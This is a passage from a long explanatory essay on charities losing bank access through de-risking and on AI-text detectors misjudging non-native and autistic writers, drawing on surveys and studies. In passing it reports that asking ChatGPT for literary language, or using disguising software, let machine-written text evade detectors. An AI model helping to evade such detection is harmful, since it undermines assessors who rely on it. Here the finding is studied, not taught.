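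The threshold formula assumes that the probability of fraud is known. A bank has to pay to estimate it, and has little reason to spend £200 checking an account worth £60 a year. It may refuse whole classes of customer or close their accounts without assessing each one, which is called de-risking. A small charity is then more likely to lose its account than an equally honest larger one working in the same country.

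Penalties add to the pressure on banks. In 2021 a court fined NatWest £264.8 million for failing to monitor the accounts of a gold dealer who had deposited huge amounts of cash. If the bank earned £60 a year from each food bank, it would need a year's income from 4.4 million of them to pay that fine.

Banks pay much less when they wrongly block a customer, so their share of the harm in the formula is small. One charity told CFG that its bank had closed its account by mistake, leaving it without £48,000 for 30 days and damaging its reputation with suppliers and beneficiaries. After the charity disputed the first offer, the bank paid £852.14. Another respondent won a ruling from the Financial Ombudsman, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, but thought the award too low because "an organisation cannot feel stress and its time cannot be wasted".

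### The Charity Finance Group's survey

CFG surveyed charities about banking in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The latest survey ran from 6 February to 30 April 2026. It was open to anyone who handled a charity's banking, and CFG and other charity bodies publicised it through their networks. The 2,416 respondents chose from a list the problems their organisation had faced in the past two years. CFG's *Banking admin takes up 12 million hours of charity time each year* (2026) compares the 2026 results with those from 2024.

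| Problem | 2024 | 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the people who can sign for payments | 75% | 53% | Verification and slow administration |
| Having to visit a branch to prove identity | 34% | 17% | Verification |
| Bank losing information the charity had supplied | 31% | 12% | Administration |
| Charges for services such as paying in cash | 20% | 37% | Pricing |
| Charges for holding an account | 27% | 35% | Pricing |
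| Limited access to in-person banking | 4% | 31% | Branch closures |

Only the first two rows have much to do with default distrust. A bank has good reason to verify a new signatory, because a criminal who got his own name added could empty the account. But some of the difficulty is inefficiency. One respondent's charity found it impossible to remove its main account holder after she died. Slow changes also leave former trustees with access to the money, so a check meant to prevent fraud can create an opportunity for it.

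Fees and branch closures are commercial decisions. An independent review for the Treasury concluded that charities' everyday needs "centre primarily on cash services", according to Civil Society's *Treasury report on access to banking services welcomed by sector figures* (2026). Branch closures also make a bank's checks harder to complete when it insists on seeing people in person. In 2024 one group's nearest branch was 40 minutes away by car and closed on Saturdays. Its three leaders all worked full time, two of them in schools, so they could go together only by taking a day's holiday.

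The fall in verification problems is probably real. Several banks told CFG that they had changed their procedures for signatories, and the three problems most closely tied to paperwork all became less common. The 2026 report also says that 13% of respondents (254 charities) reported inappropriate identity and money-laundering checks in 2024, compared with 6% (143) in 2026. But it also gives the 2024 figure as 35%, without explaining the difference.

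The size of the fall is harder to trust, because different people answered each time. Youth groups, mostly Guides and Brownies, made up 48% of respondents in 2024 and 69% in 2026. CFG says that youth groups were also over-represented in earlier years and that this has little effect on comparisons, but a rise of 21 percentage points could affect any of the figures. *Banking challenges persist for small charities* (Bristol, 2026), a preview of the results, reported that signatory problems among small charities had risen by 36.5 points since 2024. This is probably a mistake, because it would put the 2024 figure at about 17%, which can't be right if small charities made up most of the respondents and 75% of all respondents had the problem.

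The eightfold jump in complaints about in-person banking seems to come from a change in the questionnaire, since slightly fewer rural charities reported poor access when asked a separate question. In 2024, 59% of rural respondents said in-person services were "not very available" or not available at all, compared with about 55% in 2026.

CFG's best-known figure is that British charities spend 12 million hours a year on banking administration. CFG scaled up the time respondents reported spending on banking to cover the UK's roughly 204,000 registered charities. That works out at 59 hours a year for each charity, or just over an hour a week, and the total equals the work of more than 6,000 full-time employees. CFG calls the estimate conservative.

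The hours cover all banking tasks, including some any treasurer would have to do, so they don't measure time lost to distrust. The respondents may also be unrepresentative of registered charities, because many Guide units are legally excused from registering. In 2024 nearly half of respondents came from charities of this kind.

CFG warns that people who choose to answer the survey may be more likely to have had difficulties, and in 2026 every respondent reported at least one. The survey can show what goes wrong and how, and it gives a minimum count, with nearly 1,300 organisations reporting trouble changing signatories. But because of who chooses to answer, it can't show what share of all charities had that trouble.

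### What trustees tell the regulator

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, surveys trustees every year about many subjects, including banking, so its sample is less likely to attract people with a grievance against their bank. For its *Research with Trustees* (2026), researchers emailed 24,000 trustees, chosen to reflect the spread of charities by income, and a further 6,000 in Wales. They weighted the 2,947 replies they received by income and region.

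| Problem in the past year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any banking problem | 42% | 38% | 36% |
| Updating contact details or signatories | 32% | 30% | 28% |
| Opening a new account | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| Meeting identity requirements | 15% | 13% | 12% |
| Understanding what the bank requires | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Bank losing information | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Frozen or blocked account | 6% | 5% | 4% |

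These results support CFG's finding that things have improved, though they show a much smaller improvement. Part of the improvement comes from a rise, from 14% to 19%, in the share of trustees who know nothing about their charity's banking. Among the other trustees, the share with a problem fell from 49% to 45% in 2025 and 44% in 2026.

About one charity in eight had difficulty with identity checks. One in 25 had its account frozen or blocked, which can stop a charity from operating. Trustees said 60% of these blocks ended within three months, but 20% lasted longer and 7% were never resolved. Difficulties opening an account were the most likely to go unresolved, at 16%.

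These figures are also subject to self-selection, since nine out of ten invited trustees didn't reply. They leave out groups that gave up on opening an account and never registered.

Long freezes also happen outside banking, at companies that have to verify the businesses they pay. Civil Society's *Charity retailers’ Vinted accounts frozen amid ‘flawed’ onboarding process* (2026) reports that the Hospice of St Francis, which has ten charity shops, could not use its account on the second-hand marketplace Vinted for at least six months. The trade body for charity shops said platforms had suspended some accounts over a single typing mistake in a name or address.

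### Charities that send money abroad

Charities that work abroad have more trouble. In CFG's 2024 survey, 25% of those operating internationally had difficulty transferring money overseas, as did 75% of those doing international development work. A bank can see that a payment is going to a clinic in northern Syria, but it can't easily verify the clinic or follow the money once it arrives. Dollar payments usually go through an American bank, which makes its own checks and can send the money back.

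Muslim charities say they face more suspicion than others. The Muslim Charities Forum, a network of British charities, published research with the University of Aberdeen in January 2025. The research surveyed only 19 charities, according to Buaras in *UK Muslim charities face discriminatory debanking crisis, report warns of humanitarian fallout*, although Middle East Eye's *UK banking services withdrawn from four in 10 Muslim charities* presented the main finding as applying to British Muslim charities generally. Of the 19, 13 (68%) had difficulty opening accounts, eight (42%) had lost all banking services, and another 42% had serious difficulty transferring funds.

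Even if the 19 charities had been a random sample, eight out of 19 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 67%. Because they volunteered, the real rate could lie outside that range. It might be lower, because charities that have lost an account have more reason to answer. It might also be higher, because Newsio (2025) reports that most of the charities feared reputational damage from being associated with account closures, despite a promise of anonymity. The Charity Commission's 42% for 2024 is a separate measure that covers any banking problem, including a lost form.

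The individual cases are better evidence of how much harm a block can do. Buaras describes a charity that ran a hospital in a conflict zone and couldn't pay its medical staff for two months. Another waited a year for a payment to help Syrian refugee children with cancer. A third, working in the Middle East, said unpaid local suppliers had come to its offices and demanded their money at gunpoint.

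The Forum attributes part of the problem to "structural Islamophobia", along with conflict zones, cautious banks and common names on terrorist watchlists. Banks compare customers' names with these lists, so a common name can affect a charity even if its bank isn't prejudiced. If each trustee had a 2% chance of sharing a name with someone listed, a charity with eight trustees would have about a 15% chance of a false match, compared with 2% for a sole trader. The chance would be higher for people with very common names. Lists can also be wrong. According to Middle East Eye, Finsbury Park Mosque in London lost its account after someone falsely listed it as a terrorist organisation.

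A survey of Muslim charities alone can't separate the effect of religion from that of geography. A better test would compare Muslim and other charities that send similar sums to the same countries through the same bank. Banks have the records to do this, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) was the first empirical study of how de-risking affected American nonprofits. It found that two thirds of those working abroad had difficulty with financial services, and 37% had transfers delayed, some for months. Other problems included account closures, higher fees and unusual requests for documents. These difficulties also occurred outside conflict zones. When money couldn't arrive in time, 42% of nonprofits said they carried cash, which is easier to steal and harder to trace than a bank transfer.

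The Charity & Security Network surveyed nonprofits again in late 2025 for its *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force*, prepared for a 2026 international evaluation of the United States. Delayed or rejected transfers were reported by 75% of respondents. This is weak evidence that the problem has doubled since 2017, because only 20 organisations replied, 90% of them had budgets above $1 million, and the question covered nine years. Half didn't know whether access had changed since 2016, and 35% had noticed no change. Three of the 20 had moved to informal or personal payment channels, such as carrying cash or using hawala, a system of money transfer through trusted brokers.

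### The banks' reply

UK Finance, which represents British banks, says they restrict or close accounts only after careful consideration and solely to comply with regulations. In an October 2026 report on charity banking, it accepted that the rules can cause friction for charities and explained why the checks are necessary, according to Civil Society's *Legislation and regulation can hamper charities’ banking access and use, report says* (2026).

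Part of this defence is strong. A bank that fails to complete a check on the food bank's new treasurer breaks the law, and criminals can use charities to move money, or a dishonest signatory can steal a charity's funds. The law also explains some of the silence that charities complain about. A bank that suspects money laundering must report it to the National Crime Agency, and commits an offence if it then tips off the customer in a way that could harm an investigation. It may also have to hold the payment while it waits for the agency's consent.

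The ban on tipping off customers can't justify a bank's silence about a missing signature or an expired passport. A charity that hears nothing can't tell whether it is under suspicion or has made a mistake on a form, which it could correct in an afternoon. In CFG's 2024 survey, 27% of respondents couldn't get a clear explanation from their bank.

The law also does not determine how well banks carry out the checks. In the Charity Commission's *Research with Trustees* (2025), 58% of trustees whose charities used Barclays reported a banking problem, compared with 34% at CAF Bank, which specialises in charities and works under the same regulations. A year later the figures were 49% and 42%. The banks have different customers, and some of the samples are small, but a gap that narrows so quickly suggests that banks' own procedures matter as well as the rules.

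Britain has since tightened the rules on account closures. For accounts opened from 28 April 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. The Muslim Charities Forum (2025) welcomed the plans but wanted a "legally binding right to a bank account for charities". Buaras notes that Belgium, France and Italy have a legal right to an account. Charities with such a right would still have to go through identity checks, but banks would find it harder to refuse them on the grounds that the checks cost more than the account earns.

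### Revised guidance on nonprofits

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, used to describe nonprofits as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. It dropped that description in 2016 and revised its recommendation on nonprofits again in November 2023. It now asks governments to identify which organisations are at risk and apply measures proportionate to that risk, without unduly disrupting legitimate charities.

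American regulators also revised their guidance in 2021. Their manual for inspecting banks had implied that all nonprofits were high-risk, according to Charity & Security Network. In the new version, they wrote that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving charities and didn't have to collect information on individual donors or beneficiaries.

The network found little sign that this had changed banks' behaviour. In its survey of 11 financial institutions and funders, seven thought supervisors' expectations were excessive and treated most nonprofits as inherently risky. Five had declined new nonprofit accounts or funding relationships in the past three years, and four had closed, restricted or ended existing ones. But only four of the 11 were commercial or retail banks, and the network was campaigning for a lower rating for the United States, so the numbers are weak evidence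 about American banks in general.

The answers help explain why guidance may not be enough. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main reason for de-risking. The network considers it only one factor, noting that just 5% of the nonprofits it surveyed said a bank or payment company had given it as a reason. Of the 11 institutions, two named profitability as a challenge, but seven named the cost of compliance. That cost makes a small account unprofitable, and new guidance does little to reduce it if examiners keep asking for the same checks. One respondent said examiners questioned the source of a charity's funds even when most of its money came from the US government.

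## Non-native writers and the suspicion that a text was written by AI

The food bank's new treasurer can settle his bank's doubts with a passport, but a student accused of letting a chatbot write her essay has no proof that decisive, because no office records who wrote a piece of prose. Her tutor has to judge by the text, relying on his own impression or on an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text.

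A Vietnamese nurse studying for a master's degree in Britain might write her own essays in short, correct sentences, with phrases she learned for her English exam. In 2023 a typical detector was more likely than not to label that kind of writing as AI-generated. The best detectors now hardly ever do, but she may still face a tutor who uses a bad one, a reader who thinks he can recognise AI writing, or a rule against the language help she most needs.

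### How AI-text detectors work

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three families. The oldest measures how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every word (or part of a word) that could come next, so a detector can use one to look up how probable each word of an essay was in its place. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

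Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 have a perplexity of about 2.2, while four with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.04 have a perplexity of about 12.6. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their prose usually has low perplexity, and the detector flags any text below a cut-off.

But low perplexity shows only that a text is predictable. The nurse writes that nurses "play an important role in society" because she knows the phrase is correct. A model gives those words high probabilities because they appeared thousands of times in its training data. Native speakers have more synonyms and idioms to choose from and are less afraid of getting them wrong.

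Detectors in the second family compare probabilities instead of using them directly. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks whether each one makes it less probable. Almost any change lowers the probability of a chatbot's text, which already consists of likely choices, while changes to a person's text can raise or lower it. Binoculars uses two models and divides the text's perplexity under the first by a measure of how improbable the second model's own predictions are under the first. When the topic is predictable, both numbers are low, so the topic alone doesn't count against the writer.

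The third family consists of classifiers, programs trained on large collections of texts labelled as human or machine-written. GPTZero and Pangram, two widely used commercial detectors, are trained this way. A classifier may pick up patterns that nobody chose, so it is hard to explain to a student why it flagged her essay. Its errors also depend on its training examples. If few of the human examples came from second-language writers, the nurse's essay may resemble the machine-written examples more than the human ones.

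Every detection method produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the software labels a text as machine-written.

### The study that made the problem known

Early detectors were poor for everyone. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, a review article, OpenAI launched a classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. It recognised only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

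In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. The 61.3% figure is from the published version, as reported in Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89.

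The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average error rate fell to about 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from about 5% to 57%. The content of each essay stayed broadly the same, so this is good evidence that word choice caused much of the gap.

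The detectors were less likely to flag the TOEFL essays as AI-written after ChatGPT had revised them. In another test, they caught up to 100% of 31 college admissions essays that ChatGPT had written from scratch, but at most 13% once the researchers had told it to use literary language. A cheat who knew to ask for literary language was therefore less likely to be flagged than an honest candidate with a small vocabulary.

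Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their study was small. Their native speakers were schoolchildren writing about other subjects, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But the researchers found the same tendency among professionals. Among 1,574 papers accepted by a machine learning conference with a submission deadline two months before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even when reviewers had rated the papers equally highly.

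The 61% figure is still in use. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a blog post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, opens with it. Do, who founded an education technology company, adds that a study of 160 genuine student assignments found no false positives, and concludes that no single accuracy figure covers all detectors.

### Error rates from 0% to 100%

Two large studies from 2026 support this. Park and colleagues obtained 135,389 documents by non-native speakers from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers, each paired with a native-speaking editor's corrected version. Clients had submitted 104,752 of the documents between 2018 and 2022, before people commonly wrote with chatbots, so the researchers counted any flag on these as a false positive. They ran 13 publicly available detectors.

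False positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100%. Four detectors based on simple measures of predictability flagged almost everything. Among the trained classifiers, OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector flagged 93.1% of the unedited documents and MAGE flagged 16.7%. Binoculars flagged almost none, and three other detectors flagged less than 1%.

The extreme rates partly reflect how the study tested the detectors. The detectors score on different scales, so the researchers converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. The detector with the 100% rate gave the average document a score of 0.98, which suggests that the cut-off was wrong for it. The study also included no machine-written texts, so a detector with a rate of 0.0% could be excellent or could never flag anything. Some figures are also uncertain, since the paper's tables give two rates for the detector RADAR, 88.3%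 and 75.8%.

The design is better suited to measuring the effect of editing, because the author and the content stay the same. Editing cut MAGE's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised the rate of another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. If the nurse paid an editor, her risk of being wrongly flagged might rise or fall depending on which software her tutor used. For most detectors the changes were modest, and the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes.

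Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested the commercial detectors that Park and colleagues left out. They studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025, with about five essays of 250 to 500 words each. ChatGPT was released one day before the 2022 deadline, so the researchers treated all essays from the first three years as human-written. In each of those years, GPTZero confidently labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of essays as AI-written, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%. On average, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%.

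The researchers found no evidence that the detectors wrongly flagged essays by international applicants, or by people who had taken an English test, more often than other essays. They couldn't have ruled out a small difference, since at a false positive rate of 0.8%, even all 7,462 applicants would have produced only about 60 false positives. But a gap like the one in 2023 would have been obvious.

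The low rates also depend on which labels count. Both detectors can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. If an office had treated Pangram's "mixed" label as evidence of AI use, it would have wrongly suspected 11.9% of the 2022 applicants, compared with 0.5% for the plain "AI" label.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different software on different kinds of writing, with different cut-offs. Commercial companies generally adjust their detectors to keep false positives rare, whereas Park and colleagues used public tools without adjusting them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared a free, open detector with Pangram on the same 20,100 web pages, taken from a control period in which machine-written text should have been negligible. The open detector flagged 1,593 pages, or 7.9%, and Pangram flagged two.

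Detectors that rarely flag genuine writing tend to miss more AI-written text, though. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 scientific abstracts but missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the abstracts that an AI had rewritten, depending on the field.

| Genuine texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged | Source |
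|---|---|---|---|
| 91 TOEFL essays | Seven detectors from 2023, on average | 61.3% | Liang and colleagues |
| Unedited documents by non-native writers, 2018–2022 | OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 93.1% | Park and colleagues |
| The same documents | Binoculars | 0.0% | Park and colleagues |
| Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% a year | Isley and colleagues |
| The same essays | Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% a year | Isley and colleagues |
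| 5,000 scientific abstracts | Pangram | 0.02% | *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* |

Bias against second-language writers hasn't disappeared. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 test by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems, taken together, labeled essays by learners of English as machine-written more often. It also cites an audit by Jabarian and Imas in which open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text. When the auditors allowed no more than 0.5% false positives, only one commercial detector could still find AI writing. However, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points to evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. The nurse's risk therefore depends mostly on which software her tutor chooses, and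 he may not know how much that choice matters.

### Other writers with an unusual style

Autistic students and academics have also reported false accusations of AI use, and some blame a writing style that others see as formal or formulaic. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

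The difference is statistically significant but small, and it comes from one obsolete detector. The researchers had to infer who was autistic from the forum each person used. Predictability doesn't explain the difference, because the posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable (they had higher perplexity).

The detector in this study flagged under 2% of Reddit posts, while Park and colleagues report a rate of 93.1% for a version of the same detector on mostly academic and admissions documents. The two teams may have run the software differently, but formal prose probably also looks more like machine output than chatty posts do. A company that measures its error rate on one kind of writing can't assume the same rate for another.

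In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open detectors on more than 200,000 samples sorted by characteristics such as dialect, age and formality. They found consistently uneven performance, particularly on texts from underrepresented groups. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. These are self-reports, and the survey doesn't show whether software or a teacher's hunch prompted the accusations.

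### When a chatbot corrects the grammar

Much of the remaining dispute about detectors concerns people who write their own text and then ask a chatbot to correct the English, as the nurse might. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of the originals, but after an AI had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. By contrast, software that disguises AI writing reduced detection of fully machine-written text to nearly zero.

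*ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a similar result by Wang and colleagues. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of human-written letters as human. After ChatGPT polished the letters, the detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, though only 15% to 25% with high confidence.

Whether these are errors depends on what the label means. The detectors are right if "AI" means that a machine produced some of the wording. But a tutor who takes it to mean that the student didn't do the work is wrong about the nurse, whose argument and evidence are her own. Many journals and some universities allow this kind of language editing, so she may have broken no rule. In 2023, asking ChatGPT for a richer vocabulary protected second-language writers from false positives, but by 2026 a light edit could get them flagged.

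### What readers suspect

A university can switch off its detector, but its staff will still form suspicions as they read. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to read up to 100 past essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written, and to rate on a six-point scale how likely each was to be the work of AI. The officers achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70, which means they would rate a randomly chosen AI essay as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve 50%.

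Of the essays the officers placed on the AI side of the scale, GPTZero classed 67.8% as AI and the rest as human. This doesn't measure how often the officers were right, because GPTZero may have missed some AI essays that they caught. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating, which lowered the group's result.

The officers also gave lower marks to the essays they suspected. After the researchers adjusted for the applicant's background and the essay's quality, as measured by a language model, each step up the suspicion scale still went with a mark about 0.11 points lower on a six-point quality scale. That adds up to about half a point between "very likely human" and "very likely AI". Once the researchers accounted for suspicion, whether GPTZero had flagged the essay made no significant difference to the mark. Applicants wrongly suspected of using AI would therefore presumably lose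 as much as those who had used it.

These suspicions seem to affect admissions decisions. The programme banned AI but didn't run essays through a detector or investigate anyone. In 2023 and 2024, among applicants similar on about 400 characteristics, each essay flagged as AI-written was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission. The average AI user submitted 2.3 such essays, which corresponds to a chance about 3.5 points lower. The researchers can't rule out that other differences between the two groups explain the gap. If the penalty is real, applicants can't see or contest it, because an officer can mark an essay down without accusing anyone.

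Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, studied whom readers suspect of using AI. In three online experiments, participants read press releases attributed to freelance marketing writers, each shown with a name and photograph. They rated how likely it was that AI had produced the text, how good it was, and whether they would hire the writer. People had written all the press releases, so every suspicion was mistaken. The researchers had made half of them wordier by hand to provoke suspicion, for instance by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers".

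In the nationality experiment, with 272 participants, readers suspected AI in 42.0% of cases when the writer appeared to be East Asian and in 35.1% when he appeared to be a white American. The difference was significant on its own, but not when the analysis included writing style. That doesn't mean style explains the gap, since every participant saw both styles under both kinds of name. The experiment may have been too small for the fuller analysis. Readers also suspected men more often than women (42.2% to 35.3%), and that difference remained significant when the analysis included style. They didn't suspect Black and white writers at significantly different rates.

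Readers who suspected AI were much less willing to hire the writer, whoever the writer was. In the nationality experiment, participants who were sure a person had written the text rated their likelihood of hiring the writer at about 75 out of 100, while those who were sure it was AI rated it at about 40. The choice was hypothetical, and the researchers had prompted readers to think about AI by asking about it. The causation may also run partly the other way, since a reader who dislikes a press release may conclude that AI wrote it. Still, if suspicion causes even half of that drop, a second-language writer who attracts more of it will lose work.

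A non-native writer can't easily avoid this suspicion by changing how she writes. Some participants took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, and others as a sign of a human author. Participants were more suspicious of the wordier versions, which resemble what a learner might produce with a thesaurus.

Results from other tests of human judgement vary widely. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters correctly identified only five of 30 human-written texts, calling 13 AI-generated and 12 a mixture. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study by Russell and colleagues in which five people who used language models daily made one mistake on 300 non-fiction articles. The paper also cites a Japanese survey whose participants recognised human text only 31.5% of the time. Practice with the tools seems to help a good deal, but most tutors and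 recruiters have never tested their own judgement.

### A cheap substitute for a paid editor

People paid for help with their English long before chatbots. Of the 135,389 orders in the Wordvice data, 50,971, more than a third, were for editing admissions documents. Many institutions permit proofreading, so these customers weren't necessarily breaking a rule. A human editor costs money, while a chatbot costs little or nothing. A native speaker may need neither, or may have a parent who will read a draft.

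The admissions programme that Isley and colleagues studied had always required applicants to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited writing or translation help, and it added generative AI to the ban in 2023. Applicants used it anyway. In 2025, GPTZero classed at least one essay as AI-written for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic applicants. After ChatGPT's release, essays improved mainly in grammar, style and clarity, roughly as they would have with a paid editor, and by 2025 these gains were about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones.

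Applying the same penalty to every AI-written essay therefore affects international applicants 1.8 times as often. Some of them broke a clear rule by submitting essays largely written by a chatbot. But the same rule covers an applicant who only wanted her prepositions checked. An applicant who can afford an editor gets help that leaves no AI wording for a detector to find.

Universities have a reason for such rules, because a reader can learn little about an applicant's ability from an essay that anyone can get a chatbot to write. The same is now true of cover letters. But the nurse's supervised language test directly measures whether she can write in English, and a university that wants to know why she chose public health loses little by letting her correct her grammar.

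### Rare errors and many essays

Small error rates can produce many false flags. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that Washington State University's detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and that a university memo estimated almost 1,500 of the flags were probably wrong. Vanderbilt University had made the same calculation in 2023, when it estimated 750 false accusations from 75,000 papers and switched off Turnitin's detector.

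Both universities estimated their totals by multiplying the number of papers by an assumed error rate of 1%, without confirming that any of the students were innocent. Turnitin originally claimed a rate of about 1%, but later accepted that it might be up to four times higher in some cases, according to *Reimagining pharmacology education*. At the 0.02% rate that Pangram achieved on scientific abstracts, Washington State's estimate would have been about 30 false flags instead of 1,500. The upper end of that study's uncertainty range is 0.11%, which would mean about 165.

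The risk also grows with each essay a student submits. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a student who submits 40 over a degree and never cheats has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 4%. These figures apply only if errors are random. If errors occur mainly with certain writing styles, some students will never be flagged while others will be accused repeatedly.

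An accusation puts strain on a student even if it fails. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards ended with a finding of "not responsible", because the detector was the only evidence. Some of these students may have cheated, but the honest ones still had to go through a hearing. The university bears little of that strain, which gives it the same incentive to be strict as the institutions in the threshold formula.

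### The case for using detectors

Undetected cheating also harms people who write honestly, including the nurse, whose essay competes with essays that chatbots wrote. In a 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, cited by Do, 94% of British undergraduates said they used generative AI for assessed work. The share who put AI-generated text straight into their submissions had risen from 3% in 2024 to 12%.

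With a good detector, most flags are right. If 5% of essays were machine-written, and a detector caught 65% of them while wrongly flagging 0.02% of genuine ones, about one flag in 170 would be false. With OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, 87% of flags would be false. Some respected institutions trust the better tools. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked with Pangram to screen one track of its 2026 submissions, and the journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among the tools its editors use.

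Tutors without software still have suspicions, and the evidence from the admissions office suggests that commercial detectors are much more accurate than tutors are. A tutor who doubts the nurse's essay could run it through a commercial detector and drop the matter when it classed the text as human. That would protect her better than a ban on detectors that left him to rely on his own judgment, provided that she hadn't used a chatbot to correct her English.

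Even good detectors disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 that Pangram labelled as AI, GPTZero labelled 108 as human. A flag from one detector is a reason to look further. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* suggests additional evidence such as keystroke records of the writing session. It recommends training and institution-wide rules over outright bans, partly because detectors are much less reliable on short answers and on essays that a person and an AI wrote together.

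### What universities now do

Many universities are giving up AI detectors or restricting what staff can do with the results. Chopra (2026), in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, reported the trend in the United States in October, even as chatbots made large-scale cheating easier than ever. Yale has disabled Turnitin's AI detector, and Cornell's guidance is that detection is unlikely to provide "a workable solution". Washington State cancelled its contract in February. Nine South African universities described their policies to Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*. Some had stopped using detectors and one had never started. Many stressed that a detector's result can't be conclusive evidence of misconduct.

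Some universities have dropped or reconsidered Turnitin's services for reasons unrelated to false positives. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton declined to renew its contract over concerns about how the company uses students' essays. Turnitin denies the accusations. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) describes a similar review at University College London in November. Arcadia University's notice *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) explains that the Pennsylvania university suspended Turnitin's AI detection in June because the company had changed the contract terms. A university that leaves for reasons like these may never decide what its staff should do when they suspect a student of using AI.

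Cancelling a contract for an AI detector also doesn't stop a tutor from pasting an essay into a free one online. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. Some free tools are among the least accurate, so a university that drops a good detector without telling staff to avoid the others could end up with more false accusations.

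Do proposes that a detector's score should never be enough for a finding of misconduct, and that any university using a detector should publish the false positive rate it assumes alongside its own numbers of submissions and international students. The burden of proof would stay with the university, which would look at a student's drafts and version history and ask her to talk through her argument. The nurse could meet all of these requests if she had known to keep her drafts.

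## Applicants without credentials or contacts

A tutor who doubts the nurse's essay can ask her to talk through it, but people who apply to strangers rarely get that chance. Suppose a self-taught programmer looks for small jobs on a freelancing website. She has no degree, no former employer customers would recognise, and no reviews yet. Until late 2022, her best option was to write a careful letter showing that she understood the job. Now a chatbot can write such a letter for anyone, so customers have less reason to read hers.

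### How a letter worked as evidence

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how such a letter could be informative. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, so they infer it from things they can see, such as education, which takes applicants money and effort to acquire. A signal is something hard to acquire or fake that a reader can use to judge a stranger's quality.

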